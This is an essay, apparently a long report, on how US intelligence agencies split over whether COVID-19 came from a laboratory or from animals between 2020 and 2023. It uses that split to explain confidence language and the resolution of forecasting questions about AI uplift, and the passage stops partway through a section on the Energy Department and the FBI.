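# The Divided US Intelligence Assessments of COVID-19's Origin and What They Teach About Judging AI Uplift

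## How intelligence agencies state a judgment, and how forecasting questions use one

COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, and nobody has yet established how the first person caught it. In 2021 President Joe Biden asked the US intelligence agencies to update their judgment of the virus's origin. The agencies disagreed and published their disagreement. They still disagree, though some have changed position.

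By early 2025 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Energy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) all leaned toward a laboratory origin. The CIA had only just joined the other two, with "low confidence" and no new intelligence, as Fortune (2025) reported. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which coordinates the agencies' joint assessments, leaned toward a natural origin as of June 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which publishes those assessments. ODNI (2023) did not name the four agencies, or a further one that could not decide.

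Whether the US government favoured one origin depends on which bodies are counted and how the question is worded. Assuming that only the CIA changed its position after 2023, three of the eight agencies favoured a laboratory origin and four favoured an animal origin, which is half and so not a majority. If the NIC is counted as a ninth body, natural origin has a majority, with five of nine. If the question is whether any US agency thought a laboratory origin most likely, the answer is yes, and it is also yes for an animal origin.

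This also matters for forecasting, because question writers often let an official body's statement settle the answer. Some have done so for the origin of COVID-19, and others do so for AI uplift, the ability an AI system gives an attacker beyond what other available tools provide.

### The intelligence community and its elements

ODNI's *Members of the IC* lists 18 organisations in the intelligence community: two independent agencies (ODNI itself and the CIA), nine parts of the Defense Department, and seven parts of other departments and agencies. The law calls each one an element. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence Community Establishment Provisions*, new elements can be added by the President, or jointly by the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the department concerned. The Director and the department head added the Drug Enforcement Administration's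 intelligence office in 2006.

An element is often a small part of a large organisation. When newspapers write that "the Energy Department" favours a laboratory origin, they mean the department's intelligence office. The 2023 breakdown of positions covers only eight of the 18 elements, plus the NIC, which is part of ODNI.

Congress created ODNI in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessment that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026), a commentary sharply critical of the current administration, describes the office's work as mostly coordination. ODNI oversees the intelligence budget, sets priorities for collection, and manages the President's daily briefing and the NIC. It runs no operations, and the traditional complaint is that its director has too little authority over the agencies.

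The NIC coordinates joint assessments. For the 2021 study, according to ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, it brought the agencies' analysts together to test each other's arguments and took the draft through four rounds of outside review. It also took its own position on the origin, so a sentence that begins "the NIC assesses" gives one view among several, even though the NIC edits the document in which they all appear.

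Curlee and Feinberg report that Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence in mid-2026, dismissed at least 21 of the NIC's career staff. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*, also reported staff cuts at ODNI under Pulte. Jay Clayton took over in early August, according to Reuters' *Jay Clayton Sworn in as U.S. Director of National Intelligence* (2026). The cuts leave it unclear how much of the NIC remains, and anyone who had named it as the judge of a long-running forecasting question would have had reason to recheck the question's terms that summer.

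Intelligence agencies may disagree with one another, and their rules provide for it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts in every element of the intelligence community to keep their judgments independent of political considerations. Analysts should also tell the officials who read their work about significant differences between elements, but the directive doesn't require the elements to agree.

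ODNI attributed most of the differences between agencies' judgments on COVID-19's origin to how they weigh intelligence reporting against scientific publications and how they treat the gaps in both. *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren’t Scientific Conclusions*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that an intelligence assessment depends above all on whether the sources are truthful, while a scientific conclusion depends on the data and the coherence of the argument. Agencies that reach the same judgment can also differ in these ways. The FBI and the Energy Department both favoured a laboratory origin, but ODNI noted that they did so "for different reasons".

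### Likelihood and confidence

An intelligence judgment can state likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is how probable the analysts think an event is. Confidence is how strong they think the basis for that estimate is, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and their own understanding of the topic. Directive 203 sets seven likelihood bands, each with two permitted wordings.

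| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive has no such table for confidence and does not define the levels. ODNI published definitions in a 2011 overview, which FactCheck.org quoted in *Still No Determination on COVID-19 Origin* (2023), but none of the definitions includes a probability. Low confidence generally means that the information is "scant, questionable, fragmented", that it does not support solid conclusions, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources. Moderate confidence generally means that the information can be interpreted in several ways, that analysts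 have competing views of it, or that it is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough for a higher level. High confidence, by implication, requires good information with solid corroboration.

Two jars of red and black balls show how probability differs from confidence. Anna has counted the balls in the first jar and found 55 red and 45 black. Her probability that the next ball is red is 55 per cent, and drawing a few balls and putting them back will not change it. Nobody has counted the second jar, but Ben has drawn three balls from it, putting each one back, and got two red and one black. If he started out treating every possible mix as equally likely, his probability of red on the next draw is 3/5, or 60 per cent. That is higher than Anna's, but two more draws, both black, would lower it to 3/7, about 43 per cent, and he would then think black more likely. Anna can therefore report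 "55 per cent probable" with high confidence, while Ben should report "most likely red" with low confidence.

The agencies that hold low-confidence views on the pandemic's origin are in Ben's position. They can say which origin they think is more likely without contradicting themselves, and Directive 203 encourages them to do so, since analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. An agency may therefore need very little new evidence to switch from one low-confidence view to the opposite one.

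Low confidence cannot support an extreme probability, because thin evidence does not justify near-certainty. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written around 2019 and released five years later, illustrates this with two invented countries. It makes sense to say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia", but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will.

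The same paper reports that the system works badly in practice. Most agencies use the three levels but disagree on the criteria. All put the quality of sources first, and some also weigh the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance of deception. The paper also describes an apparent default to "moderate" in most products. So when the FBI holds its view with moderate confidence and other agencies hold theirs with low confidence, the labels may not come from the same scale, and a reader cannot treat the gap as a measured advantage for the FBI's side.

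Converting the published judgments into numbers is even harder, because their key phrase, "most likely", is not in the table. With only two hypotheses, the more likely one must be above 50 per cent, but it could be at 51 or at 80. (Even 55 per cent is hard to classify, because it is the border between "roughly even chance" and "likely".) The 2021 assessment also puts a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids in order to avoid confusion. Four elements and the NIC "assess with low confidence" that the first infection "was most likely caused by" exposure to an animal.

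The directive also does not specify when weak evidence should lead to a low-confidence lean and when it should lead to no position. Two agencies could share Ben's 60 per cent estimate, and one might publish a lean while the other took no position.

### The two hypotheses and the missing evidence

Natural origin means that the virus first reached a person from an infected animal outside laboratory work, for instance through farming, hunting or the wildlife trade. Laboratory origin means that the first infection came from research. ODNI counts field sampling as research, so if the first person infected was a scientist collecting specimens from bats in a cave, that would count as a laboratory origin. A laboratory origin does not imply that anyone engineered the virus. All the agencies regard both hypotheses as plausible and judge that the virus was not a biological weapon.

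According to ODNI, a firmer answer would require learning the specific path by which the virus passed from an animal to a person, or proof that a Wuhan laboratory was handling the virus or a very close ancestor before the outbreak. US analysts had neither. They also lacked clinical samples and a full picture of the earliest cases, and some relevant coronavirus data from Chinese laboratories was unavailable or unpublished. China limited a World Health Organization team's access to sites, and in July 2021 it denounced the plan for further study. Some evidence may also no longer exist, because an infection can pass through animals reared for sale and leave no trace once the animals are gone.

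Much of the information the analysts had fits either hypothesis, so they call it non-diagnostic. There is also no date by which the answer must be known, which a forecasting question needs.

### How a forecasting question gets its answer

People answer a forecasting question with a probability and are later scored on how close it was to the outcome. Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people, compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. The criteria are the written conditions under which the question resolves Yes or No, and forecasters accept them as the basis for their scores. Background material on the same page normally doesn't affect how the question resolves.

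Only administrators can declare a question's outcome on Metaculus, but the criteria usually point them to a source such as an official statistic or an agency's report. The resolution authority is the person, body or publication whose statement decides the outcome. For a few especially important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council of one or more people who decide the outcome on their own judgment. If a named source stops operating or becomes inadequate, the administrators try to find a functional equivalent, unless the criteria rule that out.

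Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check from the political scientist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitively whether a question's criteria came true? "Did the first human COVID-19 infection come from research?" passes, given ODNI's definition of research, although only a clairvoyant could answer it today. "Will the US intelligence community conclude that it did?" fails, even though it concerns public statements that anyone can look up, because it doesn't specify whether one agency is enough or whether a low-confidence view counts as a conclusion.

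Some forecasting questions are about what a particular organisation will say. Others are about the truth, and use the organisation's figures as an acceptable approximation. Metaculus concedes that the wording often leaves it unclear which the writer intended. A forecaster predicting the truth about the virus should study the virus, but one predicting an agency's statement should study the agency's leadership, its past positions and its willingness to publish a weak judgment.

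A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. It resolves as Ambiguous when the state of the world remains unclear because reports conflict or the expected information never arrives. Administrators can annul a question when what happened is clear but the criteria failed to cover it, or when events overturned one of the question's assumptions. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts on Ambiguous or Annulled questions, whether the forecaster said 95 per cent or 5 per cent. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023 and before then used Ambiguous for both kinds of failure.

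Under these definitions, a question about the virus itself would probably resolve as Ambiguous if no new evidence arrived by its deadline. If a question asked about "the intelligence community" and the agencies split in a way its writer hadn't foreseen, annulment seems more fitting, because everyone can see what each agency said and the question lacks only a rule for combining their judgments.

### Why questions about AI uplift rely on a verdict

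Uplift is the difference between what someone achieves with AI and what they would have achieved without it, and usually only the first can be observed. Suppose investigators arrest someone who used a chatbot while writing malicious software or trying to grow a pathogen. They can confirm from the chat logs that the person used AI, but not how far the same person would have got with a search engine, textbooks and older software, and nobody can rerun the attempt to find out.

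Experiments can supply the missing side by giving AI to one group of volunteers and not to another. But researchers cannot let volunteers finish a real weapon, so they set safer stand-in tasks. Somebody must judge what a better score on those tasks means for a real attack. Developers and governments also withhold some details because publishing them could help attackers.

A question writer who needs an answer by a fixed date tends to ask whether a named government body, company or expert panel will declare that uplift has occurred or passed some threshold. Forecasters then have to predict that body's judgment, including how much evidence it will require and whether its members will agree.

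## The agencies divide: the assessments of 2021

The intelligence community began with a single public position. In ODNI's *Intelligence Community Statement on Origins of COVID-19* (30 April 2020), the agencies agreed with "the wide scientific consensus" that nobody had made or genetically modified the virus. They left open whether the outbreak began with infected animals or with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, and promised to keep examining the question. The statement included no confidence levels.

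The subject was already political. On the same day, President Donald Trump complained that the virus "should never have been allowed to escape China", according to PBS's *U.S. intel concludes virus not manmade, still studying lab theory*. The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, later wrote that Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had pressed the agencies hard to blame the Chinese government.

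Some government scientists also took a laboratory origin seriously early on. ODNI's *Document Index, 18 June 2026 Release of COVID-19 Documents* (2026) lists a report of 27 May 2020 from the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, titled "COVID-19 Lab Modification Conditions Present at WIV". WIV is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose scientists study bat coronaviruses. ODNI declassified the report only in 2026. In *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know considers the report one of the few available explanations of why some officials thought a laboratory origin worth pursuing so soon.

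### May 2021: most agencies decline to choose

Biden asked for an updated analysis in March 2021, soon after he took office. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that Avril Haines, his director of national intelligence, testified in April that the agencies did not know how the virus had first reached people. Biden received the analysis in May and published its main finding on 26 May in his *Statement by President Joe Biden on the Investigation into the Origins* (2021). Two elements of the intelligence community leaned toward an infected animal as the source and one leaned more toward a laboratory accident, "each with low or moderate confidence". The majority thought they had too little information to judge either more likely.

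ODNI described the same split the next day in a statement that Intelligence Community News reprinted as *ODNI issues new statement on COVID-19’s origins*. Neither Biden nor ODNI gave a total, so outsiders could not tell how many elements made up the majority. The phrase "low or moderate" also did not show which of the three leaning elements was most confident.

Biden gave the agencies 90 days to reexamine the virus's origin. He asked them to list further lines of inquiry, including specific questions for China, and asked the national laboratories to help. He also told the agencies to keep Congress fully informed, an instruction that Republicans later accused them of ignoring.

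*Biden orders probe into origins of coronavirus* (Miller and Madhani, 2021) reported that the administration had treated the laboratory theory as a fringe idea for months, and that its officials still strongly doubted it. Biden also hoped the review would head off Republican complaints that he was soft on China. Some officials said privately that the answer, if anyone ever found it, would change nothing.

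### The 90-day review

The NIC organised the review around three questions: whether the outbreak began with animals or in a laboratory, whether anyone had genetically engineered the virus, and whether it was a biological weapon. In June, analysts from across the community met for two days to work through an "analysis of competing hypotheses", a technique that involves marking each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The inconsistent pieces are the useful ones, because a fact that fits both hypotheses cannot rule out either.

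The exercise ruled out neither origin. ODNI reported that most of the intelligence was consistent with both, and that the analysts did not believe the reports that conflicted with one of them. Before drafting began, the NIC also held a debate in which teams tried to make the strongest case for each origin. Some outside reviewers asked for more emphasis on the points of agreement. In emails that ODNI (2026) has since released, an official advised against one possible reviewer as "too politically 'hot'".

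The President received the classified assessment in August. On 27 August ODNI released the two-page *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which lists the main findings. On 29 October it released a 17-page text that repeats those findings and adds the reasoning. Both documents give the same count of agencies for each view.

| Position | May 2021 | August 2021 | Confidence in August |
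|---|---|---|---|
| Natural origin more likely | 2 elements | 4 elements and the NIC | Low |
| Laboratory origin more likely | 1 element | 1 element | Moderate |
| No position | A majority of elements | 3 elements | None stated |

ODNI did not name any of the elements, but reporting in 2023 made clear that the one favouring a laboratory was the FBI. The Conversation listed the FBI and the Energy Department as the two agencies on that side, and Scientific American noted that the Energy Department had changed its position while the FBI was only restating its own.

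In May 2021, the most common position among the intelligence agencies was undecided. By August, it was a low-confidence lean toward natural origin. If both counts covered the same eight elements, the undecided group shrank from five to three and the natural-origin group gained two. ODNI did not attribute this change to any particular discovery. The large undecided group in May was not a settled result, since the balance changed within three months even though the agencies still lacked the evidence they most wanted.

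### Where the agencies agreed

The agencies agreed on more than the headlines suggested, but ODNI published a confidence level for only one of the shared judgments below.

| Judgment | Support | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| The virus probably first infected people through a small exposure no later than November 2019 | The community as a whole | None stated |
| China did not develop it as a biological weapon | Broad agreement | None stated |
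| It probably was not genetically engineered | Most agencies; two thought the evidence insufficient | Low |
| It was not the result of laboratory adaptation | No analyst thought it was; some could not tell | None stated |
| Chinese officials did not know of the virus before the outbreak | The community as a whole | None stated |

Laboratory adaptation means growing a virus repeatedly in animals or cells so that it accumulates random mutations, rather than editing its genome directly. The analysts thought that producing SARS-CoV-2 by adaptation would probably have taken years and would have required a more closely related starting virus than any yet known.

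In April 2020 the agencies had agreed without qualification that nobody had genetically modified the virus. Sixteen months later, most of them held that view with low confidence and two would not commit themselves. Those that held it had found no genetic signature of engineering and no known virus that could have served as a base. Outsiders were most suspicious of the furin cleavage site, a stretch of the spike protein that helps the virus infect cells. Similar sites occur in natural coronaviruses, which swap genetic material with one another, so this virus could have acquired its own without human help.

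They kept their confidence low because some engineering techniques leave no trace, as a student at the Wuhan institute had shown in a 2017 dissertation. Nor does anyone know the full range of coronaviruses in nature, which makes it hard to judge how unusual a feature is. (The institute had combined parts of different SARS-like viruses in earlier work, but the agencies thought this revealed nothing about whether it had engineered this one.)

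The judgment that the virus was not a weapon rested on different grounds. ODNI wrote that the people making the allegation relied on scientifically invalid claims, had no direct access to the institute, or were suspected of spreading disinformation. Those are good reasons to dismiss the accusers, but not direct evidence about what China's military was doing. An agency could still reject the weapon theory more firmly than the engineering theory, since a virus engineered for civilian research would not be a weapon.

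The wording also shifts within the longer document. Its opening page states that Chinese officials "did not have foreknowledge" of the virus, while the chapter on the subject states that they "probably did not". The chapter on weapons includes "probably" in its heading but not in its main judgment. A forecasting question about how firmly the agencies had ruled something out could therefore have had two answers based on the same 17-page document.

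### The case for each origin

Analysts who favoured a natural origin started from the fact that earlier new diseases had come from animals, including the two previous coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS. The COVID-19 virus can infect many mammals, including minks, cats and raccoon dogs, and people in China came into contact with such animals by farming, trafficking, selling and rescuing them. Traders at Wuhan's markets sold live raccoon dogs and civets, often in poor conditions, and farmers elsewhere in Hubei province bred raccoon dogs and minks.

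These analysts also argued that a scientist might catch a virus while collecting specimens, but that hunters, farmers and merchants have more chances to catch one because they are far more numerous and handle animals all the time. Nobody had found the animal source, but the analysts replied that such searches have often taken years and have sometimes failed.

They also gave weight to the institute's behaviour. Its researchers identified the new virus early in the pandemic and then turned to studying it, which suggested that they had not known about it before. Some analysts added that Chinese authorities would have noticed a suspected laboratory exposure sooner than an infection in the general population.

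The case for a laboratory origin started with the location of the first recorded clusters, which were all in Wuhan. The closest known relatives of the virus in bats came from another province, Yunnan, but the institute's researchers collected samples around China and could have brought the virus to the city. Their own publications showed that they sometimes worked without precautions these analysts considered adequate. A researcher could have caught the virus in an experiment or on a field trip, had a mild illness or none, and never sequenced the virus. A Chinese investigation might then find nothing, because the few people involved might not know that anything had happened.

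The largest gap in this case was that the agencies had no indication that the institute had worked with the virus or a close ancestor. The nearest known relative, RaTG13, came from a mineshaft in Yunnan where the institute had taken samples, but its genome is only about 96 per cent similar. ODNI said an immediate ancestor would probably have to be more than 99 per cent similar, and noted for comparison that humans and chimpanzees are about 99 per cent alike.

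Reports that several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019 did not strengthen either side's case. The symptoms were consistent with COVID-19, but ODNI judged that even a confirmed hospital admission would not establish which illness the patient had.

The three undecided agencies took no position because their analysts could not agree on one without more information. Some analysts favoured a natural origin, some favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence, and others thought the two equally likely. The published count is therefore a poor guide to how individual analysts divided. A single new report, or a few changes of staff, could plausibly have led one of these agencies to favour either origin.

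### How the same material led to different answers

ODNI attributed the split to differences in how the agencies weighed evidence. Those differences are visible in its account of the two cases, where both sides often used the same facts.

The two sides disagreed about what the distance between Yunnan and Wuhan implied. Those who favoured a laboratory origin thought someone must have carried the virus, and the institute's researchers were known to make such journeys. Those who favoured a natural origin gave the distance little weight, because the animal trade also covers long distances. The closest known bat relative of the first SARS virus also came from Yunnan, and that epidemic began in Guangdong, hundreds of kilometres away.

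Analysts who favored a natural origin counted the institute's apparent ignorance of the virus before the outbreak as evidence against a laboratory accident. It is evidence against an accident that the staff knew about, but much weaker evidence against an unnoticed infection, which is what analysts who favored a laboratory origin had in mind. ODNI allowed for this, writing that if there had been an accident, Chinese officials were probably unaware of it for the first months.

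Each side also had an explanation for its missing evidence. Natural-origin analysts lacked an infected animal but pointed out that infections can disappear from farmed herds. Laboratory-origin analysts lacked a record of the virus in Wuhan before the outbreak but pointed out that researchers might never have sequenced it. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make it harder for a failed search to count against either theory.

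A piece of evidence can fit both hypotheses and still be more probable under one of them, a difference the simple marks of the June exercise would not capture. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a natural origin is four times as likely as a laboratory one, based on past outbreaks. She then considers the outbreak's location, a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. If she thinks that location is twice as probable under a laboratory origin as under a natural one, her odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and she gives a natural origin a 67 per cent probability. A colleague who also starts at 4:1 but thinks the location is five times as probable under a laboratory origin ends at 4:5, and gives a laboratory origin 56 per cent. A third analyst, who starts at 2:1 and thinks the location is twice as probable under a laboratory origin, ends at even odds and leans neither way.

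These numbers are invented, and no agency published any. They show that agencies could have reached all three positions in the 2021 count from the same facts, without faulty logic or secret information. They do not explain why the FBI held its view with moderate confidence when other agencies stopped at low. ODNI said agencies were generally reluctant to go higher because the evidence was ambiguous and there were plausible arguments on the other side, and both reasons applied to the FBI's view too. The FBI may have had better grounds, or it may have used "moderate" more freely.

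The Huanan seafood market in Wuhan is an example of how heavily the assessments depended on the science available that summer. Chinese investigators had first treated the market as the likely source, and made a link to it part of the definition of an early case. By 2021 some scientists thought that people had caught the virus elsewhere and then spread it at the market, partly because some early patients had no known link to the market. Two years later an article in The Conversation cited studies of environmental samples and of where early patients lived as strong evidence that the market was the epicentre. An agency that gives priority to scientific publications would have more reason to respond to those studies than one that relies mainly on intelligence reporting.

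### What would have changed their minds

Besides proof of how the virus passed from animals to humans or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had it, the agencies most wanted details about the earliest patients. If those people had spent time in the countryside or worked in the animal trade, a natural origin would seem more likely. A shared workplace or some other location of interest could also change the assessment in either direction.

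ODNI ended the longer document with questions for China. It asked how investigators had traced the first patients' contacts, whether hospitals had filled up unusually early, and what animals were on sale at four named markets in Wuhan, one of them a pet market. It also wanted data from Chinese coronavirus research, some of which had been released late. For example, the institute collected eight other coronaviruses from the Yunnan mine in 2015 and did not fully disclose them until 2021.

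Nearly all of this information was in China, and the agencies thought a firm answer would most likely require Beijing's help, which they did not expect to get. Chinese officials were promoting the theory that the virus had arrived on imported frozen food, which ODNI called "extremely unlikely". The agencies read China's obstruction partly as a sign that its government did not know where an investigation would lead. If so, the refusal to cooperate was weak evidence for either origin, because a government unsure of the answer would have reason to obstruct whichever was true.

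ODNI also conceded in the report that if a traveller had caught the virus elsewhere and brought it to Wuhan, the agencies might never learn where the first infection occurred, even with full cooperation.

### The Republican criticism and the replies

Republicans were unimpressed by the August summary from the start. Representative Mike Gallagher thought it could have been three words long, "we don't know". The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency’s ‘case’ for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*, which quoted him, was mostly about the single agency that favored a laboratory origin. Gallagher's version was a fair description of what was known, but it left out that five bodies had published judgments leaning toward a natural origin and one toward a laboratory origin.

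The most detailed criticism came on 14 December 2022 from the Republican minority on the House Intelligence Committee. Representative Brad Wenstrup wrote the report, according to CNN (2022). The minority's *Second Interim Report on the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* concentrated on the review's third question, whether the virus was a biological weapon, and mostly did not address how the agencies split between a natural and a laboratory origin. It concluded that there were "indications" that the virus might have been tied to China's biological weapons programme and escaped in an accident at the Wuhan institute. The minority had seen no sign that China's military released the virus on purpose.

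ODNI published the agencies' confidence in their answers on origin and engineering, but not on whether the virus was a biological weapon. The minority argued that this misled the public about whether that question was closed. The omission matters, because readers who saw "low confidence" beside one judgment and nothing beside the next could easily assume that the second was firmer. But the minority exaggerated when it claimed that ODNI had given confidence levels for nearly every other assessment. ODNI gave none for the date of the first infection, laboratory adaptation or what Chinese officials knew.

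The complaint about missing evidence is harder to judge. The minority wanted the published assessment to discuss a Chinese military research institute that had long worked with the Wuhan institute on coronaviruses, and a military team's application for a COVID-19 vaccine patent in February 2020. Some experts had told reporters that such an early application implied the work had begun by November 2019. This evidence is circumstantial, and the minority itself called the resulting theory "plausible to hypothesize". The minority also referred to classified intelligence that it believed undermined a key claim in the classified assessment. Mike Turner, the committee's senior Republican, asked Haines about the contradiction in August 2022 and had received no answer by December. Readers without a security clearance can't tell whether that intelligence was as important as the minority believed.

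The longest dispute was over outside experts. The minority suspected that scientists with conflicts of interest had steered the agencies away from the weapon theory, and wanted their names. Haines replied on 24 November 2021 that the agencies had consulted more than 50 experts. She described their fields and attached a list of publications, but did not name them. Congress then held back part of ODNI's budget until it supplied the names. In May 2022 ODNI sent the same document again and said that it had complied and would spend the money. The committee responded by doubling the amount to be withheld the following year.

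When the Republicans wrote to each element separately, some replied that they had consulted no outside experts and others that they had consulted many. That might help explain why the agencies weighed the science differently. But the letters also went to elements that had taken no part in the count, and the Republicans did not report which elements gave which answer.

An ODNI official dismissed the charge of one-sidedness in an internal email, writing that "every expert they named was consulted by the IC". Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher, quotes the email in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* (2026), where she rejects a later allegation that the government scientist Anthony Fauci had manipulated the assessments. The email answers the claim that the agencies had ignored experts sympathetic to a laboratory origin, but not the question about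 conflicts of interest, which nobody could examine without the names.

The committee's Democratic majority published its own report a day after the Republicans, on a different subject. The House Intelligence Committee (2022) examined how the agencies had performed in the first months of the pandemic and recommended a permanent centre for global health security within ODNI. The earliest activity it found was on 31 December 2019, when an analyst at a military medical intelligence centre logged a public notice about the outbreak. The committee found that the agencies relied on open sources and diplomatic reports through January because they had not directed secret collection at the problem quickly enough.

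## The Energy Department changes its position and Congress orders disclosure, 2023

The public learned of the next change in the count of agencies from The Wall Street Journal. On 26 February 2023, *Lab Leak Most Likely Origin of Covid-19 Pandemic, Energy Department Now Says*, by Gordon and Strobel, reported that the department now considered a laboratory leak the most likely origin. They based this on a classified update to the 2021 assessment, less than five pages long, which had recently gone to the White House and key members of Congress. Congress had not asked for the update, and officials did not say whether they would publish a version of it.

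People who had read the update told the Journal that the department held its new view with "low confidence". Two sources told CNN the same (Herb and Bertrand, 2023, *US Energy Department assesses Covid-19 likely resulted from lab leak*). The department neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokesman declined to discuss the details and said the department supported its intelligence staff's work.

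### What officials would confirm

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told CNN the same day that the intelligence community had no definitive answer. On 27 February, John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, told reporters that "there is just not an intelligence community consensus", according to the transcript in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He would not confirm the Journal's story, which he described as reporting on "a possible preliminary indication". When a reporter asked why the department had changed its position, he referred her to the department.

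Kirby was right that there was no consensus, but reporters learned very little from his statement. There had been no consensus in 2021 either, and a single dissenting agency would be enough to prevent one.

In November 2022 the FBI had also refused to share details of its work with Senator Roger Marshall, citing a Justice Department policy on continuing investigations, and it declined to comment for the Journal's story. Two days after that story, FBI director Christopher Wray said on Fox News that the bureau had "for quite some time now assessed" that the pandemic's origins were "most likely a potential lab incident in Wuhan". Cercone and Jacobson (2023) quoted him for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and noted that he said he could not share classified details.

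Wray was restating the FBI's 2021 view, and the quoted sentence includes no confidence level. Within three days, two agencies appeared to have announced support for the laboratory-leak explanation, although only the Energy Department had changed its position and only the FBI had spoken publicly.

ODNI did not publish the department's new position until 23 June, 117 days after the Journal's story. A forecasting question about the change could have resolved in February if credible news reports counted, but not until June if it required an official publication. With a May deadline, a question requiring official publication would have resolved as No, even though the department had already changed its position.

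### Whether the department had been undecided

The sources disagree about the department's earlier position. The Journal reported that the department had been undecided, and Cercone and Jacobson quoted The Washington Post saying the same. The opinion article in Scientific American counted the department among the four agencies that had favoured a natural origin, which would make the change a reversal.

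The published counts can be used to check this.

| Position | August 2021 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural origin more likely | 4 elements and the NIC | 4 elements and the NIC |
| Laboratory origin more likely | 1 element (the FBI) | 2 elements (the FBI and the Energy Department) |
| No position | 3 elements | 2 elements (the CIA and one unnamed) |

The laboratory group gained one member, the undecided group lost one and the natural-origin group stayed at four. If the department had left the natural-origin group, an undecided agency would have had to replace it at about the same time. But *Still No Determination on COVID-19 Origin* says that the Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post all reported that no other agency had moved. The department was therefore almost certainly one of the three undecided elements in 2021, and Scientific American was wrong on this point.

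The difference affects how much weight the change deserves. An agency that gives up the opposite view has presumably found something that outweighed its earlier reasons, whereas an undecided agency may have needed little to take a side.

### What is known of the department's reasons

The Journal attributed the department's conclusion to "new intelligence", but officials would not describe it. A senior intelligence official said the agencies had updated their assessment in light of new intelligence, further study of academic literature and talks with outside experts. The official was describing the whole update, so the statement does not show which of the three persuaded the department. The New York Times reported that some officials briefed on the intelligence thought it relatively weak.

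The scientific literature, by contrast, had mostly been moving toward a natural origin. In July 2022 the journal Science published two studies supporting that view. One found that even early cases with no known link to the Huanan market were centred on it. The other estimated that the virus had passed from animals to people twice, a few weeks apart. A laboratory accident would be hard to square with that estimate, because two similar viruses would have had to escape in quick succession. The department may have doubted these studies or had evidence that it thought outweighed them.

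Michael Worobey, a co-author of both, told the Associated Press it "speaks volumes" that the department's information apparently hadn't persuaded the other agencies. He also doubted that the people making these assessments had the scientific expertise to understand the most important evidence. The Scientific American article, whose author once worked at the department's Los Alamos laboratory, rated the department's expertise highly and the FBI's much lower. But it said the department's new view was not a reason to abandon the natural-origin hypothesis unless the department published its evidence.

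Three years later, U.S. Right to Know argued in *Energy Department’s lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence, records suggest* that the department may instead have been clarifying what it had meant in 2021. Internal emails that the group obtained by suing the department show that in August 2022 some Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee were confused by the department's contribution to the 2021 review, and that the NIC asked the department for help with a reply. One department official thought the committee was taking the language out of context but agreed that it needed clarifying. Another conceded that "we clearly traded too much clarity for brevity", while an analyst thought the original wording was clear.

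The emails also show a dispute among the department's laboratories. Analysts at the Pacific Northwest laboratory had compared the virus's furin cleavage site with similar sites in two other human coronaviruses. A Los Alamos analyst objected that the comparison used such a short stretch of genetic code that readers could not see how distantly related those viruses were. The analyst called the omission "either a large mistake or disingenuous". The objection concerned one argument against engineering, and the analyst did not argue for a laboratory origin.

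These emails make it plausible that "undecided" poorly summarized the department's view in 2021, but they do not establish that the department already leaned toward a laboratory origin, because the assessment itself remains hidden. The group used "likely" in its headline, but wrote in the article only that the change "might not have been" a response to new information.

Other records are no more conclusive. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) released 28 heavily redacted documents, including a note of 25 August 2021 titled "Department of Energy Positions on SARS-CoV-2 Origins". Department staff wrote the note because they expected questions about "our stated positions" in the 90-day review. But the review also assessed whether the virus was engineered or developed as a weapon, so the department could have had several positions without choosing between the two origins.

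One of the few readable scientific passages is in a July 2021 email with the subject "Illness". An analyst at the Pacific Northwest laboratory wrote that diarrhoea occurs in about 10 per cent of COVID-19 cases and in roughly 4 to 14 per cent of adult influenza cases, depending on the strain. The email was probably about the reports of sick researchers in Wuhan. If so, the symptom was little help in determining which of the two diseases they had.

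By September 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had narrowed the records covered by the request to three documents and was still withholding parts of all three. More than three years after the department changed its position, readers outside the government could not check its reasoning.

### Why the department and the FBI may not support each other

ODNI and the Journal both reported that the department and the FBI had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. That difference could strengthen or weaken the case for a laboratory origin, depending on what the reasons were.

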